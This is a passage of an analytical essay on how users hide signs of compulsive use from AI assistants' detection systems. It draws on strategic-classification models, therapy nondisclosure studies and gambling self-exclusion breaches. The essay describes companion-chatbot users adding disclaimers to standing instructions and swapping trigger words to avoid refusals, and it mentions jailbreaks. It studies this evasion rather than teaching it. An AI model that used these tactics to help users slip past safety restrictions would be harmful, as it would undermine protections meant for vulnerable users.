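People with more to gain also seemed to respond more strongly. Expecting recommendations added 4.7 ratings among those who used music services more than once a week, compared with 1.5 among the rest. The 1.5 figure comes from only about 200 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But if friction works the same way, the heaviest users of an assistant will try hardest to influence what it detects.

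In a survey after the experiment, about 47% of participants described adapting their behaviour to algorithms in everyday life. Some ignored songs they liked so that the service wouldn't play too many similar ones. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied a lot across ten runs. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) reports a later survey of 100 people, in which most had tried to shape their own recommendations and 32 had tried to influence what other people saw.

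Both studies are about recommendations, where users mostly want the algorithm to understand them. A user who hides compulsion doesn't want to be understood, and has more at stake than the quality of a playlist. Cen and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that people respond quickly to what they believe an algorithm measures, but an AI company can't use it to estimate how many users will hide compulsion.

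### Wrong guesses

People who know the rule may still respond to it poorly. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave 100 participants a bar chart of the true weights an AI system placed on parts of a college application. The participants had ten hours to divide among those parts on behalf of a relative. Each of the first four hours spent on a part added five points to its score, each of the next four added two and a half, and any further hour added one.

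| Parts of the application | Weights | Participants | Best possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Similar | 27 | 21 |
| 4 | Similar | 25 | 14 |
| 2 | Unequal | 24 | 5 |
| 4 | Unequal | 24 | 1 |

When the four weights were unequal, the best answer put eight hours into the interview. Participants gave it about four on average, and 18 of the 24 wasted time on the least important part. When the weights were similar, everyone who got it wrong spent too long on the part with the lowest starting score. They may have been fixing what looked worst instead of what would help most.

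Users of an AI assistant have no bar chart, so they will probably make more mistakes than these participants. Some will do nothing because they wrongly think that they are safe or that hiding is hopeless. Others will change too little, or change something the company doesn't measure.

Such mistakes limit the drop in recall for a while. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the company flagged 80 of the 100 compelled users and 90 of the others. Suppose half the flagged people in each group try to hide, but only a fifth of those who try hide the right signal. The company still flags 72 compelled users and 81 others, so recall drops from 80% to 72% and precision stays at 47%.

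Compelled users probably meet friction more often, which gives them more chances to correct a wrong guess. If three fifths of the compelled users who try now pick the right signal, while other users do no better than before, the company flags 56 compelled users and 81 others, for a recall of 56% and a precision of 41%. Each participant in Ebrahimi and colleagues' study answered only once, so the results don't show how fast people improve.

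Wrong guesses can also damage signals that the company doesn't use yet. If users believe that late-night chats count against them, some will move those chats to the morning. Late-night activity will then be less useful as a signal if the company later decides to use it. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites Ebrahimi and colleagues' findings as a reason to model people's actual biases rather than assume that users are perfectly rational.

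### How hiding spreads

Users don't all have to discover the rule for themselves, since they can copy someone who has. In Couto and colleagues' model of lenders and borrowers, a strategy becomes more common when it pays better than average. The same equation can describe hiding. If *h* is the share of users who hide, and hiding always works, then

d*h*/d*t* = *h*(1 − *h*)(*qL* − *k*),

where *qL* is again the expected loss from friction and *k* the burden of hiding. Hiding spreads slowly while few people do it, because there are few to copy, and then speeds up.

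Suppose that in the beginning 1% of users hide, and the ratio of those who hide to those who don't doubles every month. After three months only about 7% are hiding, and the company might conclude that its signal is safe. But half of users are hiding before the end of the seventh month, and 90% by the end of the tenth.

Real users would probably learn more slowly, because people in the model can see what works for others. Someone who is ashamed of her habit may never post about how she hides it. Couto and colleagues also describe earlier work in which imitation partly protected a classifier, and the more people relied on copying, the less harm there was.

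The company can change its rule in the meantime, but researchers disagree about whether changing it faster helps. Couto and colleagues found that faster retraining can favour faking in cases where a lending market can settle in two ways. Lenders may set a moderate standard that unqualified borrowers meet by faking, or a strict one that stops the fakers but forces qualified borrowers to make extra effort. The moderate standard and successful faking resulted from 30% of the starting points the researchers tried when lenders adapted at the same speed as borrowers, and from 52% when lenders adapted five times as fast.

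In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about fast updates. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers write whatever gets past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, they have to consider how the filter will react to the new emails. The spammers then move first and the filter responds. For a standard type of classifier, Zrnic and colleagues proved that both sides can prefer this to the usual order, in which the filter moves first.

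Couto and colleagues suggest the results may differ because their model has many competing lenders, while Zrnic and colleagues' has a single decision-maker. An AI company resembles the single decision-maker when it sets a rule for its own users, but those users can choose among rival assistants.

A more serious problem for an AI company is that Zrnic and colleagues' classifier learns from correctly labeled examples. A spam filter can get these from readers who report spam, but nobody reliably tells an AI company which users were acting compulsively. If the company retrains the classifier on its own past flags, users who hid successfully will be labeled healthy, and updating every night would only repeat that mistake more often.

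### Secrecy and disclosure

Keeping the rule secret makes it harder to learn, and the earlier result from Hikri and Rosenfeld suggests that some vagueness can improve accuracy. But secrecy can also lead to more mistakes. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, where each rule's weight is a fraction *γ* of the next one's. In the worst cases, the decision-maker makes about 1/(1 − *γ*) times as many mistakes as with a public rule, or ten times as many when *γ* is 0.9. In other cases, the number of mistakes grows with how many different kinds of people can make themselves look the same.

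Part of the reason is that people can tell when gaming a public rule is pointless. Someone who can't meet the standard leaves her features alone, so the decision-maker sees her as she is. If the rule is secret, she may change her features in the false hope of passing, which makes them less informative. These worst-case results assume that the decision-maker learns the truth after every decision. An AI company doesn't, so Shao and colleagues' numbers don't apply, but contented users could well distort their behaviour for the same reason.

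Secrecy about what sets off the friction may not last long. ChatGPT's users worked out roughly what caused the switches within weeks of the announcement. OpenAI also got complaints about its lack of transparency.

There is also a moral case for disclosure. When compulsion is rare, most people who meet friction may not be compelled, and they can't correct a mistake they don't know about. A user who picked one model and gets another has a further complaint.

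Many users ask for explanations themselves. Of the 27,560 posts in which Wu found an explicit claim, 46% asked OpenAI to be more accountable, which included disclosing and explaining major changes, responding to users' concerns and taking responsibility for its decisions. Wanting an explanation doesn't mean a company owes users one. The better argument is that people need to know the reason for a decision to contest it, and this argument is stronger for a lockout than for a reminder.

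A company can tell a user that it has switched her to another model, and broadly why, without publishing its thresholds. But she can still use each notice to check whether her latest change in behavior worked. She could learn a lot this way in one evening if the company judges each message separately. If it judges a pattern over several months instead, she learns much less that she can use, so the company can explain more.

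## Claiming to endorse one's use and withholding the signs

The simplest way to find out whether someone endorses her use of an assistant is to ask her. Frankfurt's distinction depends on what a person thinks of her own desires, and she usually knows that better than a classifier does. But the question "Is this what you want?" works well only while the answer has no unwelcome consequences. If saying no leads to a lockout, a user who would have said no has a reason to say yes.

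Economists call such an answer cheap talk, meaning that the listener can't verify it and the speaker faces no direct penalty for lying. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model, in which a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. With an AI assistant, the user is the sender, and the company is the receiver that decides how much friction to add.

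### What a yes is worth

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 users are compelled. For simplicity, we assume that all 100 are unwilling addicts in Frankfurt's sense and that the other 900 endorse their use. A researcher asks everyone whether they want to use the assistant as they do, and promises that their answers will have no consequences. Of the endorsing users, 90% say yes. So do 30% of the compelled users, perhaps out of embarrassment. A yes is therefore evidence of endorsement, because endorsing users are three times as likely as compelled users to give it.

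The company then starts adding friction for everyone who says no, and the rates rise to 95% and 90%.

| | Endorsing users who say yes | Compelled users who say yes | Compelled share of yes answers | Compelled share of no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at stake | 810 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 3.6% | 44% |
| Friction for a no | 855 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 9.5% | 18% |

Users who endorse their use are now only 1.06 times as likely to say yes as compelled users are. Since 10% of all users are compelled, a yes lowers the company's estimate that a user is compelled from 10% to 9.5%, which hardly justifies asking. A no is still informative, because compelled users are twice as likely to give it. But only 10 of them do, down from 70, and the company also adds friction for 45 people who endorse their use.

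These rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Friction can change compelled users' answers much more than endorsing users' answers, because most endorsing users say yes anyway, while most compelled users would say no without the friction.

### How much honesty survives

A user's answer can be reliable even when the assistant acts on it. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything and be believed if the receiver wants the same thing, but messages convey no information if their interests are exactly opposed. A user who wants the assistant to stop her at eleven is close to the first case, because a truthful answer gets her what she wants. A user who wants as little interference as possible, whatever her condition, will give whichever answer brings the least.

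Many users are probably somewhere in between and would accept some friction, but less than the company would choose. Crawford and Sobel showed that in such cases the sender, here the user, reveals only a rough range that contains the truth.

Suppose that each user's need for friction is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The company wants to match the friction to the need, while each user wants 0.1 less than she needs. Penalties grow with the square of the error. Only two distinct answers can then remain in use, "mild" and "serious", and the dividing line is at 0.7. Users below the line say "mild" and get friction of 0.35, the average need in that group. Users above it say "serious" and get 0.85. Someone exactly on the line wants 0.6, which is halfway between those two levels of friction, so she has no reason to prefer either answer.

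A user who needs 0.65 therefore gives the same answer as one who needs 0.05. If the gap between what users want and what they need grows from 0.1 to 0.25, the dividing line moves up to 1 and nobody says "serious".

*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports surveys with 53 responses and interviews with 16 people, a mix of chatbot users and mental health professionals, about conversations in which a chatbot refused to continue. Some users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing, which is a popular proposal. One clinician described asking clients to rate their suicidal intent from one to five. Such questions should work at first, especially with people the system has misunderstood. But once users know that a four triggers an intervention and a two doesn't, they may choose a rating according to whether they want an intervention, or always give a low one.

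Real people also dislike lying, so they are probably more honest than the model predicts. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and, at the other, communication in which people can withhold information but can't falsify it. An AI company gets both kinds of evidence. A user's statements about her motives are close to cheap talk, but her record of late nights is hard to falsify, though she may be able to hide some of it from the company.

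### Disclaimers from companion users

A performed endorsement is a statement or act intended to avoid friction by presenting use as freely chosen. It may still be true, as when a novelist who is happy with her long evenings tells the assistant so only to avoid a time limit.

The closest evidence from AI assistants comes from *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a study of people in relationships with companions they had mostly created on general-purpose chatbots. The study draws on 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews, collected between October and December 2025, soon after ChatGPT had begun switching some conversations to a more cautious model.

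Two of the 13 interviewees had added disclaimers to their standing instructions (the text a chatbot applies to every conversation) saying that they knew the relationship was a simulation. One of them also replaced a word that might have triggered the platform's restrictions with a harmless one. Lee and colleagues write that many participants adjusted how they spoke to avoid refusals, but name only one interviewee in support. They name six who moved their companion to another service or to a model on their own computer.

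One interviewee wouldn't use a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's restrictions) because it felt to her like trying to hack her companion. In the earlier model of hiding, this reluctance is part of *k*, the burden of hiding. It may keep users from gaming some signals, but probably not those they can avoid by adding a sentence they believe.

The survey asked how often people used strategies to steer their companions, such as editing a companion's memory or writing instructions for it. Respondents tended to report using them more after a model update that harmed the relationship, and after joining a community of other companion users. However, people also steer companions to change the companions' humour or remind them of shared history, so these answers don't measure how many respondents were trying to avoid restrictions.

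The Reddit data also cover what people discussed rather than what they did. Lee and colleagues sorted 2,000 threads by topic and found 89 about refusals and guardrails and another 60 about automatic switching to safety models. The switching threads had the most negative tone of any topic.

The sample is small and self-selected. Lee and colleagues received 502 survey responses, of which 80 remained after they removed spam and 43 after they checked quality. They recruited through companion communities and TikTok, so people who gave up quietly when the restrictions arrived were unlikely to take part. The researchers say the survey results are not meant to generalise. Two of the 13 interviewees wrote disclaimers to keep restrictions from triggering, which establishes that some users do this but can't support an estimate that 15% of companion users do.

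The restrictions also mainly concerned emotional and romantic content, and nobody in the study was trying to pass a test for compulsion. But if a company treated a belief that the companion is a person as a sign of dependence, users could easily reuse the same disclaimer to appear to endorse their use.

Such a disclaimer can be both strategic and sincere. Of the 28 survey respondents who answered questions about their companion's mind, most leaned towards thinking it could reason and make decisions, but they were more inclined to deny that it had feelings or was conscious. Many could honestly have written that the relationship was a simulation, but they would have had no reason to do so if the platform hadn't been looking for signs that they believed otherwise.

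Even a sincere disclaimer reveals little about compulsion. A gambler can know how a slot machine works and still be unable to leave it. A disclaimer in standing instructions also stays the same every night, so the company can't learn from it whether the user's feelings about her use have changed since she wrote it.

### Topics that users leave out

Withholding a sign is less conspicuous than making a false statement, and often easier. In *The fragility of AI companionship*, Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 people with close relationships to chatbots, mostly ChatGPT and Character.AI. They recruited through Chinese social media, but the participants lived in Asia, Europe, North America and Australia. Topic avoidance was one of four ways these users coped with uncertainty about their companions.

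Zhang and Xie describe users who avoided topics that triggered warnings or blocks, though these restrictions concerned sexual content, not compulsion. One user worked out the criteria and then "just avoided those topics altogether." Another searched online to find out why the system had blocked a chat. She learned that she should change her own messages, for instance by shortening her replies, and found that this helped.

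But one participant stopped discussing his career with his companion because its answers were poor. A company reading the transcript couldn't easily tell him apart from someone avoiding a restriction, because both stop mentioning a subject. Silence about regrets would be just as ambiguous, since a user may have learned not to mention them or may no longer have any. Zhang and Xie don't report how many people avoided topics for either reason, so the study doesn't show how common this behaviour is.

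Some users become more guarded without meaning to evade a rule. A participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* told a chatbot that one drink now made him much more tired than it had when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and he should see a doctor. He said such responses left him unsure how the company would use his information. Someone in his position has a reason to leave alcohol out of the next conversation, even if he has no drinking problem to hide.

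Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, found a similar unease among 17 people with AI partners. Seven worried about how platforms monitored or used their data, and some felt that moderation limited what they could safely share. Some also hid the relationship from a human partner. One woman bought rings for herself and her AI partner but avoided wearing them when her husband was home. If a company checked what a user said against what her family said, the family would sometimes know less than she had already told the chatbot.

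Users may tell a chatbot more than they tell other people, partly because they expect little to happen as a result. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 21.3% said they had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant feared being admitted to hospital, because nobody else could look after her husband, who had Alzheimer's disease.

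However, only 5.9% gave distrust or fear of the care system as their most important reason, while 49.0% gave an interpersonal one, such as not wanting to burden or worry someone. If a chatbot added friction, such as locking a user out for the night, she still wouldn't feel that she was burdening a friend.

The people most likely to trigger an intervention seemed to want it least. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to an explicit disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Three replies continued the conversation, and three offered crisis resources or a handoff to a person. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked the replies offering resources or a handoff an average of 1.30 places higher than the others. The difference was 0.54 for people who had had such thoughts and 0.07 for those with two or more markers of risk.

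The survey measured preferences about an imagined reply and didn't ask whether anyone had hidden suicidal thoughts from a chatbot. Suicidal crisis also differs from compulsive use. But if the same gradient holds for compulsion, the users a company most wants to hear from will have the strongest reason to keep quiet. Ni and Yang (2025) similarly argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that an abrupt refusal may discourage people from seeking help later, but their paper is a viewpoint with no new data on how often this happens.

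### What people hide from therapists and doctors

Therapy is a useful comparison because clients go there to talk about their problems and still hold a lot back. The psychologists Matthew Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 547 clients whether they had ever lied to their therapist about any of 58 topics. According to Refinery29's *We're Lying & Keeping Secrets From Our Therapists*, 93% had lied at least once, and 54% had lied about how bad they felt. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy reports that 31% had lied about suicidal thoughts.

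The 93% includes anyone who told even one lie about any of 58 topics, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The figures for particular topics are more relevant to an AI company. TIME reports that almost a third of the clients Farber and his colleagues studied had lied about their use of drugs or alcohol, and 21% had lied about their eating.

Farber told the magazine that people sometimes hide an addiction because they don't want to stop. They expect that once the therapist knows, she will keep asking about it or press them for a plan to quit. A therapist can't cut off their access to anything, so the prospect of unwelcome questions seems to be enough to make some people hide an addiction.

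Embarrassment was a more common motive, which 61% of participants cited. This kind of concealment would occur even if the answer had no consequences, which is why the earlier example assumed that 30% of compelled users say yes when nothing is at stake. Some people find it easier to be honest with a chatbot because they don't expect it to judge them. An assistant may therefore start with more candid users than a therapist has, but lose that advantage once it acts on what they tell it.

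Patients conceal things from doctors for similar reasons. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports surveys of two online samples, with 2,011 and 2,499 people. Among those who had experienced depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault, 47.5% in the first sample and 40.0% in the second had withheld at least one of these from their clinician. About 70% of those who withheld something were embarrassed, and more than half didn't want to be judged or lectured. Many also didn't want to have to do something difficult afterwards, such as taking medication or seeing a therapist.

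Consequences most clearly discourage disclosure when they can include hospitalisation. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), 70% of 66 therapy clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts gave fear as a reason. Blanchard concluded in *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (2017) that therapists may need to explain much more clearly what leads to hospitalisation. Clients may be more willing to talk about suicidal thoughts if they know that doing so won't automatically put them in hospital, but a client determined to avoid hospital would also learn from the explanation what to leave out.

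Acting on one disclosure can also prevent later ones. A clinician in *Beyond the Single Turn* said that when she has to escalate a client's suicidal intent, the client often feels betrayed and decides not to tell her anything again. She said she hopes to repair the relationship afterwards, but she doubted that an AI could. One user in the study went to Gemini after ChatGPT refused a request.

People can withhold signs on questionnaires too. *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* describes interviews with patients who had reported no suicidal thoughts on a standard health questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. One reason for not reporting such thoughts was fear of what would happen next, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits* (2018). Some patients, though, may have answered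 truthfully and become suicidal later.

*Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* mentions the saying that clinicians should double the amount of alcohol a patient admits to drinking, to correct for under-reporting. Like the lowered limit on late-night sessions, this rule works only if everyone under-reports to about the same degree, and it fails for a heavy drinker who says she doesn't drink.

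None of these studies compares the same people's answers with and without consequences, so they can't show how far friction would move the 30% in the example towards 90%. They also don't cover gamblers. A gambler answering an operator's welfare check would be a closer parallel to a flagged user of an assistant than a therapy client is, because the operator can close the account and the gambler may only want the questions to stop. A therapy client usually wants something from the person asking.

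### Lying, self-deception and changes of mind

Suppose four users each tell an assistant at midnight that they are happy with how they use it. The first is content. The second wants to stop and is lying to avoid a lockout. The third has deleted the app four times but believes she was just taking breaks. The fourth means what she says, but at three that afternoon she sincerely wanted to be in bed by eleven.

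These are their answers to "Is this what you want?" at different times and with different stakes:

| User | Afternoon, nothing at stake | Midnight, nothing at stake | Midnight, friction at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lying | No | No | Yes |
| Self-deceived | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes with craving | No | Yes | Yes |

A company that asks only when it is about to add friction gets the answers in the last column, which are the same for all four users. Asking in the afternoon, with nothing at stake, separates the second and fourth users from the other two. But the company still can't tell those two apart, since both say no in the afternoon and yes at midnight. To separate them, it would have to ask at midnight and convince them that nothing depended on the answer, which is hard once users know it has acted on such answers before.

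Rewording the question will not identify a user who is deceiving herself, because she believes her answer. TIME quotes the psychotherapist Amy Morin on a similar case, in which a person with a drinking problem drinks heavily every day and then insists she didn't drink much that week. Morin attributes this to denial and says people often need help to accept a problem before they can be honest with themselves. The record of four deleted apps is better evidence than anything the self-deceived user would say, though it can't show whether she is deceiving herself or lying.

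Researchers face the same ambiguity when people's answers change. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Some may have concealed their thoughts from the interviewer, but others may have felt better by then, because suicidal thoughts come and go, as cravings do.

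The fourth user poses the hardest problem, because neither of her answers is false. If the company overrides what she says at midnight, it sides with one of her sincere views against another. It could favour the afternoon view because she formed it while the craving was weak and will probably hold it again tomorrow. But people also make resolutions out of guilt or because someone has criticised them, and a lonely user may understand better at midnight than in the afternoon what the conversation is worth to her. Someone who dismisses her own screen-time limit raises the same question about which of her decisions should count.

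Frankfurt's distinction helps to state the problem but doesn't settle it. If the fourth user still wants to act on her wish to stop at midnight, but keeps typing, she is unwilling and her yes is wrong. If she no longer wants to act on that wish, she endorses her use for the moment. She may not know which is true, and that could change within an hour.

A transcript rarely contains enough to distinguish these cases. It records what a user chose to type, usually when she was using the assistant most, and omits the times when she wished she wouldn't use it. Even warm or needy messages don't show which case applies, because seeking emotional support from an AI doesn't in itself imply reliance on it, according to *From Reliance to Overreliance*.

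A long chat history can help expose concealment when it contains a contradiction. If a user writes on Monday that she must stop and on Thursday that she has never wanted to, the company knows that at least one statement was untrue or that she has changed her mind. But a user who lies carefully won't write the first message. Lying to hide one's gambling is one of the diagnostic criteria for gambling disorder, yet a clinician can count only the lies she discovers, and she usually needs evidence from outside the conversation to discover them.

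## Split accounts and moving to services that cannot see the user

Displacement means moving the same activity to an account, device or service that the detecting system can't monitor. A company's usage records are harder to falsify than anything a user says about herself, but they cover only what she does on that company's service. If she spends half the evening on a rival assistant, the company will underestimate her total use even though its records are accurate.

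Most of the evidence on how often people split accounts or switch services comes from gambling. Gamblers who self-exclude ask to be barred from gambling for a set period, and any gambling during that period is a breach, whether it is with an operator that barred them or elsewhere. Self-excluding usually puts on record a person's wish not to act on the urge to gamble, so researchers can count how often people later go against that wish.

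### What each scheme can see

The simplest self-exclusion schemes cover a single venue. A casino can turn away a gambler its staff recognise, but it doesn't know whether she has gone to another casino. An online operator can close her account and refuse to open a new one in her name. She can then easily register with a different site, as Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020) point out in *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*.

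Governments set up national registers to close that gap. Sweden's register, Spelpaus ("gambling break"), has covered all licensed operators since January 2019, and licensed sites check it whenever someone logs in. Australia's BetStop has covered licensed online and telephone betting since August 2023. By December 2025, 53,308 people had registered with it and 34,266 registrations were active (Eccles, 2025, *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop*).

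| Scheme | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One venue | People at its own door | Other venues and all online gambling |
| One online operator | Accounts in the gambler's name on its own site | Every other operator |
| National register | The gambler's identity at every licensed operator it covers | Unlicensed sites, games outside the scheme, and play under someone else's identity |

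Gambling self-exclusion schemes leave out some games, some of which allow large bets. Sweden's Spelpaus doesn't cover lottery tickets sold in grocery shops or the small-stakes casino tables in some restaurants. Australia's BetStop doesn't cover in-person betting or online keno, a lottery-style game with a draw every three minutes. Some sites let people spend up to $1,000 on each keno draw.

A national register also holds people's identities but not their betting histories. A betting company that sends a customer's details to BetStop learns only whether they match someone on the register. BetStop can therefore stop a registered gambler from moving between Australia's nearly 200 licensed companies, but it can't detect that an unregistered person is betting heavily with ten of them. Australian law also bars the companies from warning each other about a registered person who is trying to get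 round the exclusion.

### Moderate at every operator

A rule that looks at one account at a time will miss someone who divides her gambling among several. Sweden had a rule of this kind during the pandemic. From July 2020 through 2021, a gambler could lose no more than 5,000 kronor a week (about €450) at any one operator's online casino, according to Miles, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*. Here are the weekly losses, in kronor, of two invented gamblers under that rule:

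| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C | Operator D | Operator E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one operator | 5,000 (stopped) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Splits her play | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |

The gambler who splits her play across five operators loses four times as much as the other gambler but never reaches a limit. Each operator sees her stop well short of the limit, which looks like self-control.

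Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 200 of an operator's customers each lose about 4,000 kronor a week there, and 20 of them are splitting total losses of 20,000 kronor across five operators. If the operator starts flagging people at 3,500 kronor, it flags all 200 and is right about only 20, a precision of 10%. Those 20 can then add a sixth operator, which lowers their losses at each to about 3,300 kronor. In the earlier example of late-night sessions, the company could correct for gaming because nobody could hide more than five sessions. A gambler who splits can hide a larger share of her losses with every operator she joins, so no fixed correction will work for long.

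Splitting accounts can also make a sign of compulsion look like restraint. People with a gambling disorder often chase their losses, which means they keep gambling to win back what they have lost. If a gambler loses at one site and moves to another to recover the money, the first operator sees someone who stopped after a loss, and the second sees an ordinary first deposit.

Gamblers seem to respond to limits at one operator by playing at others. *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling* (Håkansson and Åkesson, 2022) cites a survey about a loss limit that applied to each operator separately. Gambling elsewhere after reaching the limit was common among people with at least a moderate risk of gambling problems. This finding doesn't show how many people spread their money across operators beforehand so that none ever checks on them. Some bettors also keep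 several accounts just to compare odds, so an operator that found out about a customer's other accounts couldn't assume evasion.

AI companies have the same problem. Suppose the woman who chats for five hours a night divides the time equally among three assistants. Each company sees 100 minutes, and she never gets the reminder that China's rules require after two hours of continuous use. She may not be avoiding anything, since many people use different assistants for different tasks. Moving to another service can also make a failed attempt to stop, probably the best signal of compulsion, look like a success. If she deletes one app and opens another half an hour later, the first company knows only that she left.

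### How many self-excluders gamble anyway

Swedish researchers have run four surveys about Spelpaus among members of a commercial web panel. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) compares the results, but only two of the surveys give a breach rate.

| Survey | Respondents | Had ever self-excluded | Of these, gambled while excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
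| September 2019 | 2,002 people, including non-gamblers | 4% | Not reported |
| May 2020 | 997 people who had gambled online at least 10 times in the past year | 7% (65 people) | 38% (25 people) |
| March 2021 | 1,064 gamblers | 5% | Not reported |
| May 2022 | 1,505 people who had gambled at least once in the past year | 9% (135 people) | 49% (65 people) |

The increase from 38% to 49% may not be real. The groups were small, so the margins of error are wide, at about 27% to 50% for 2020 and 40% to 57% for 2022. Even if nothing had changed, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in six. The two surveys also sampled different people. If anything, frequent online gamblers should be more likely to breach, so the difference in samples doesn't obviously explain the higher figure in 2022. But by then Spelpaus had been running for more than three years, so people had had more time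 to self-exclude and then breach the exclusion.

Håkansson and Komzia report that 82% of those who breached had used online casinos, compared with 52% in 2020. The 82% represents 40 people, but 65 people breached. Forty is 82% of 49, so the percentage probably leaves out 16 people who didn't name a game. If those 16 had not used online casinos, the share would be 62%, and the increase since 2020 would be 10 percentage points instead of 30.

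Neither survey measures evasion of the register alone. In 2020, 9 of the 25 people who breached had played lotteries at physical outlets, which Spelpaus doesn't cover. Someone who bought one lottery ticket at a shop counts as having breached, and so does someone who gambled every night at an unlicensed casino.

Members of the web panel tend to have more education and income than other Swedes, and they reported their own behaviour from memory for a reward worth about a euro. More seriously, both surveys recruited only people who had gambled in the past year. They therefore missed anyone who self-excluded for the whole year and never gambled. Those people are some of the register's clearest successes, so the surveys probably overstate the breach rate. They may also understate it if some people are too ashamed to admit a breach.

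People with more serious gambling problems seem to have breached their self-exclusion more often. In the 2022 survey, 89% of those who breached had at least a moderate risk of gambling problems, compared with 69% of those who didn't. These shares imply that about 55% of self-excluders with at least a moderate risk had breached, compared with about 25% of the rest. In the earlier model of hiding, this would make *g_c* larger than *g_n*, which lowers precision as well as recall. But the questionnaire covered the previous 12 months, so gambling during the exclusion may have raised some people's scores.

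Patients' records give a better idea of where people go. Miles and colleagues reviewed the records of patients who first came to a gambling clinic in southern Sweden between January 2019 and August 2021. Of 114 who had used Spelpaus, 67 had gambled anyway, 38 said they hadn't, and the records lacked this information for the other 9. Forty of the 67 had used unlicensed sites, 14 had used another person's identity, 3 had gambled at physical venues, and the method wasn't recorded for 10.

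The clinic's breach rate of at least 59% is a poor guide to self-excluders in general, because people for whom Spelpaus was enough had less reason to seek treatment. Håkansson and Åkesson's higher figure, 41 of 60, comes from some of the same patients. The split between methods is more useful. Among patients whose records give a method, 70% had used sites outside the register, and a quarter had used an identity that wasn't self-excluded. Some minors similarly get round limits on video games by playing on an adult's account.

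*Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* (Tjernberg, Helgesson and colleagues, 2025) describes the 38% and 49% as shares of people who used unlicensed operators, but the surveys behind those figures asked which games people had played, not who ran them. The paper also cites a Swedish Gambling Authority survey that did measure unlicensed gambling during self-exclusion and found it among 25%.

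People do not clearly get around national registers more often than schemes at physical venues. A review summarised by Håkansson and Widinghoff found that between 8% and 55% of people had got back into casinos they were excluded from, depending on the study. The range for other physical venues was 9% to 59%, and between 12% and 75% of people in casino schemes had gambled somewhere else. These ranges are wide enough to include the Swedish figures. One reason to expect more breaches online, Håkansson and Komzia suggest, is that nobody has to walk past staff who know about the exclusion.

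### Evasion, failed checks and marketing

Breach rates count all breaches together, whether they happened because a gambler evaded the check, the operator didn't carry it out properly, or someone advertised to her while she was trying to stay away.

According to Eccles, Australians get round BetStop mainly through mismatched personal details, accounts in another person's name, and bets that someone else places for them. Some mismatches are accidental, because BetStop verifies names against official documents while a betting company may hold a customer's preferred name or an old address. The Australian press reported in 2024 that a man who had registered different details lost more than $70,000 while excluded.

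It is unclear how often this happens. The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, told the review that it was getting about 20 to 30 complaints a month about deliberate circumvention, and that the number was falling. But it had received only 669 complaints of any kind about BetStop in two years, or about 28 a month, so the two figures may be counts of different things.

Of the 669 complaints, 53% were about excluded people being able to bet and 17.6% were about excluded people being able to open an account. Either problem could result from evasion or from a poor check. Another 19.6% were about companies that hadn't closed accounts, and 9.8% were about marketing. At least 29% of the complaints therefore concerned something the gambler didn't control.

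Complaints are a poor measure of evasion, because a gambler who gets past the check has little reason to report it unless she wants her money back. Betting companies told Eccles that some self-excluded people keep their winnings if they win and cite their exclusion to seek a refund if they lose. The incentive to do this is real, though these are anecdotes from companies that would have to pay the refunds.

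Each betting company's share of BetStop's costs depends on how often it checks the register, and several companies argued that this discourages frequent checks. The ten largest companies made about 95% of the 21.9 billion checks up to the end of 2024. Eccles kept the charging method, partly because companies that check less often run a higher risk of penalties. By the end of August 2025, the regulator had opened 21 compliance investigations and finished 12.

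Self-exclusion rules can hide a gambler's history. Companies must permanently close a gambler's account when she joins BetStop, Australia's self-exclusion register, and she has to open a new one if she returns. Some companies can't link the two accounts, so she looks like a new customer to them. More than 5,800 people had returned to the register after finishing an exclusion. Stopping and starting like this could be a sign of harm, but a company that sees only the latest account will miss it. Eccles recommended that companies keep the old records and use them to look for harm.

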